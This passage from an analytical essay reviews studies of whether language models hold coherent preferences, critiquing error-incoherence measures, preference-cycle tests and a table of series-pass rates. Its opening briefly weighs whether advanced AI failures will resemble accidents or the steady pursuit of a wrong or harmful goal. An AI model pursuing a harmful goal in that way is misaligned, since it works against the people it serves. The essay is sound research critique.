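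Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics object that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the usual sense. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. A system that successfully pursues a harmful goal in 999 attempts out of 1,000 could score high if its rare errors are random. Bias can also come from a lack of ability, so a fall in bias in the imitation experiment does not show that larger models are less likely to adopt a wrong goal.

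The finding about long reasoning is open to a different objection. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the higher error-incoherence. To allow for this, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer ones still had higher error-incoherence. But perhaps more of the possible answers can be justified with long reasoning than with short reasoning, in which case the result reflects the questions as much as the models.

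A defender can reply that developers are already reducing total error, so it is useful to know what the remaining failures will look like. That is fair, but what those failures look like is a separate question from whether a model's preferences fit one ranking. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent in a summary they revised after criticism. Their results are therefore weak evidence for the hot mess theory and do not show that capable models have disordered preferences.

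### Testing the preferences of language models

Researchers can also test whether AI systems have consistent preferences without relying on an analogy with humans. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had the models choose between pairs. For any three outcomes, random answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time. The models' rate of cycles fell as they became more capable, and was below 1 percent for the largest.

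Fewer cycles need not mean better-ordered preferences. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three outcomes and picks the better of any two with probability *p*. The chance that its three answers form a cycle is:

*p*²(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.99, cycles fall from 24 percent to about 1 percent, even though the ranking stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models answered more decisively, so a fall in decision noise may explain at least part of the trend.

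Their other tests had conflicting results. Larger models valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, as expected utility requires. But when the researchers offered a choice between $1,000 now and another amount up to five years later, the choices of larger models fitted a hyperbolic formula better and an exponential one worse. A hyperbolic discounter can reverse her plans as a reward gets closer, so the larger models looked less coherent on this test. The researchers did not check whether the models reversed any plans. The models may also have picked up the pattern from human writing.

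These choices were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer and then answered it. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between cycles and a standard index of capability. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.86 to −0.32, and it should be wider because several models come from the same developers.

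Some models strongly tended to choose whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Because the researchers randomised the order, this tendency made their choices look random and produced cycles. Without the six most affected models, the correlation was −0.60. In another experiment, models chose between realistic work tasks and began the one they picked. Without the affected models, the correlation in this experiment weakened to −0.25 and was no longer significant, though 13 models are too few to rule out a strong trend.

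Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because choices based on an option's position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging behaviour. But if weaker models do badly because they favour one position, the trend shows that more capable models avoid this crude error, and is weaker evidence that they rank the tasks themselves more coherently.

In *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar reached the opposite conclusion about capability. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 statements, mostly from Mazeika's list, and arranged seven versions of each from worst to best. Each model compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A series passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

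| Model | Series passed, reasoning off | Series passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini. Even with reasoning on, it did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, which passed 60 percent. The models understood which versions were better, since they picked the better one at least 90 percent of the time when they compared two versions of the same statement directly.

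This test is flawed, however, because it counts ties as passes. A model that always picked the first option would choose every version half the time, since each pair appeared equally often in both orders. It would therefore pass every series, although the same habit makes a model look incoherent in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Opus 4.6's average choices hardly changed from the worst version to the best, which may have raised its score. The test is also very strict, since one small dip fails a whole series. It is therefore good evidence that capable models still contradict themselves, but poor evidence about how coherence changes with capability.

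The effect of reasoning is easier to interpret, because Ajayi and colleagues compared each model with and without it. Letting a model work through a problem before answering improved the results for five of the six models in the table, and by far the most for the GPT-5.4 family. The prompts also changed when reasoning was on, so they may account for some of the difference.

Reasoning may also explain some of the trend that Wang and colleagues found. Of the ten most capable models on their list, eight could reason before answering, compared with three of the ten least capable. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability, researchers would need to test models across the whole range of capability with reasoning on and off.
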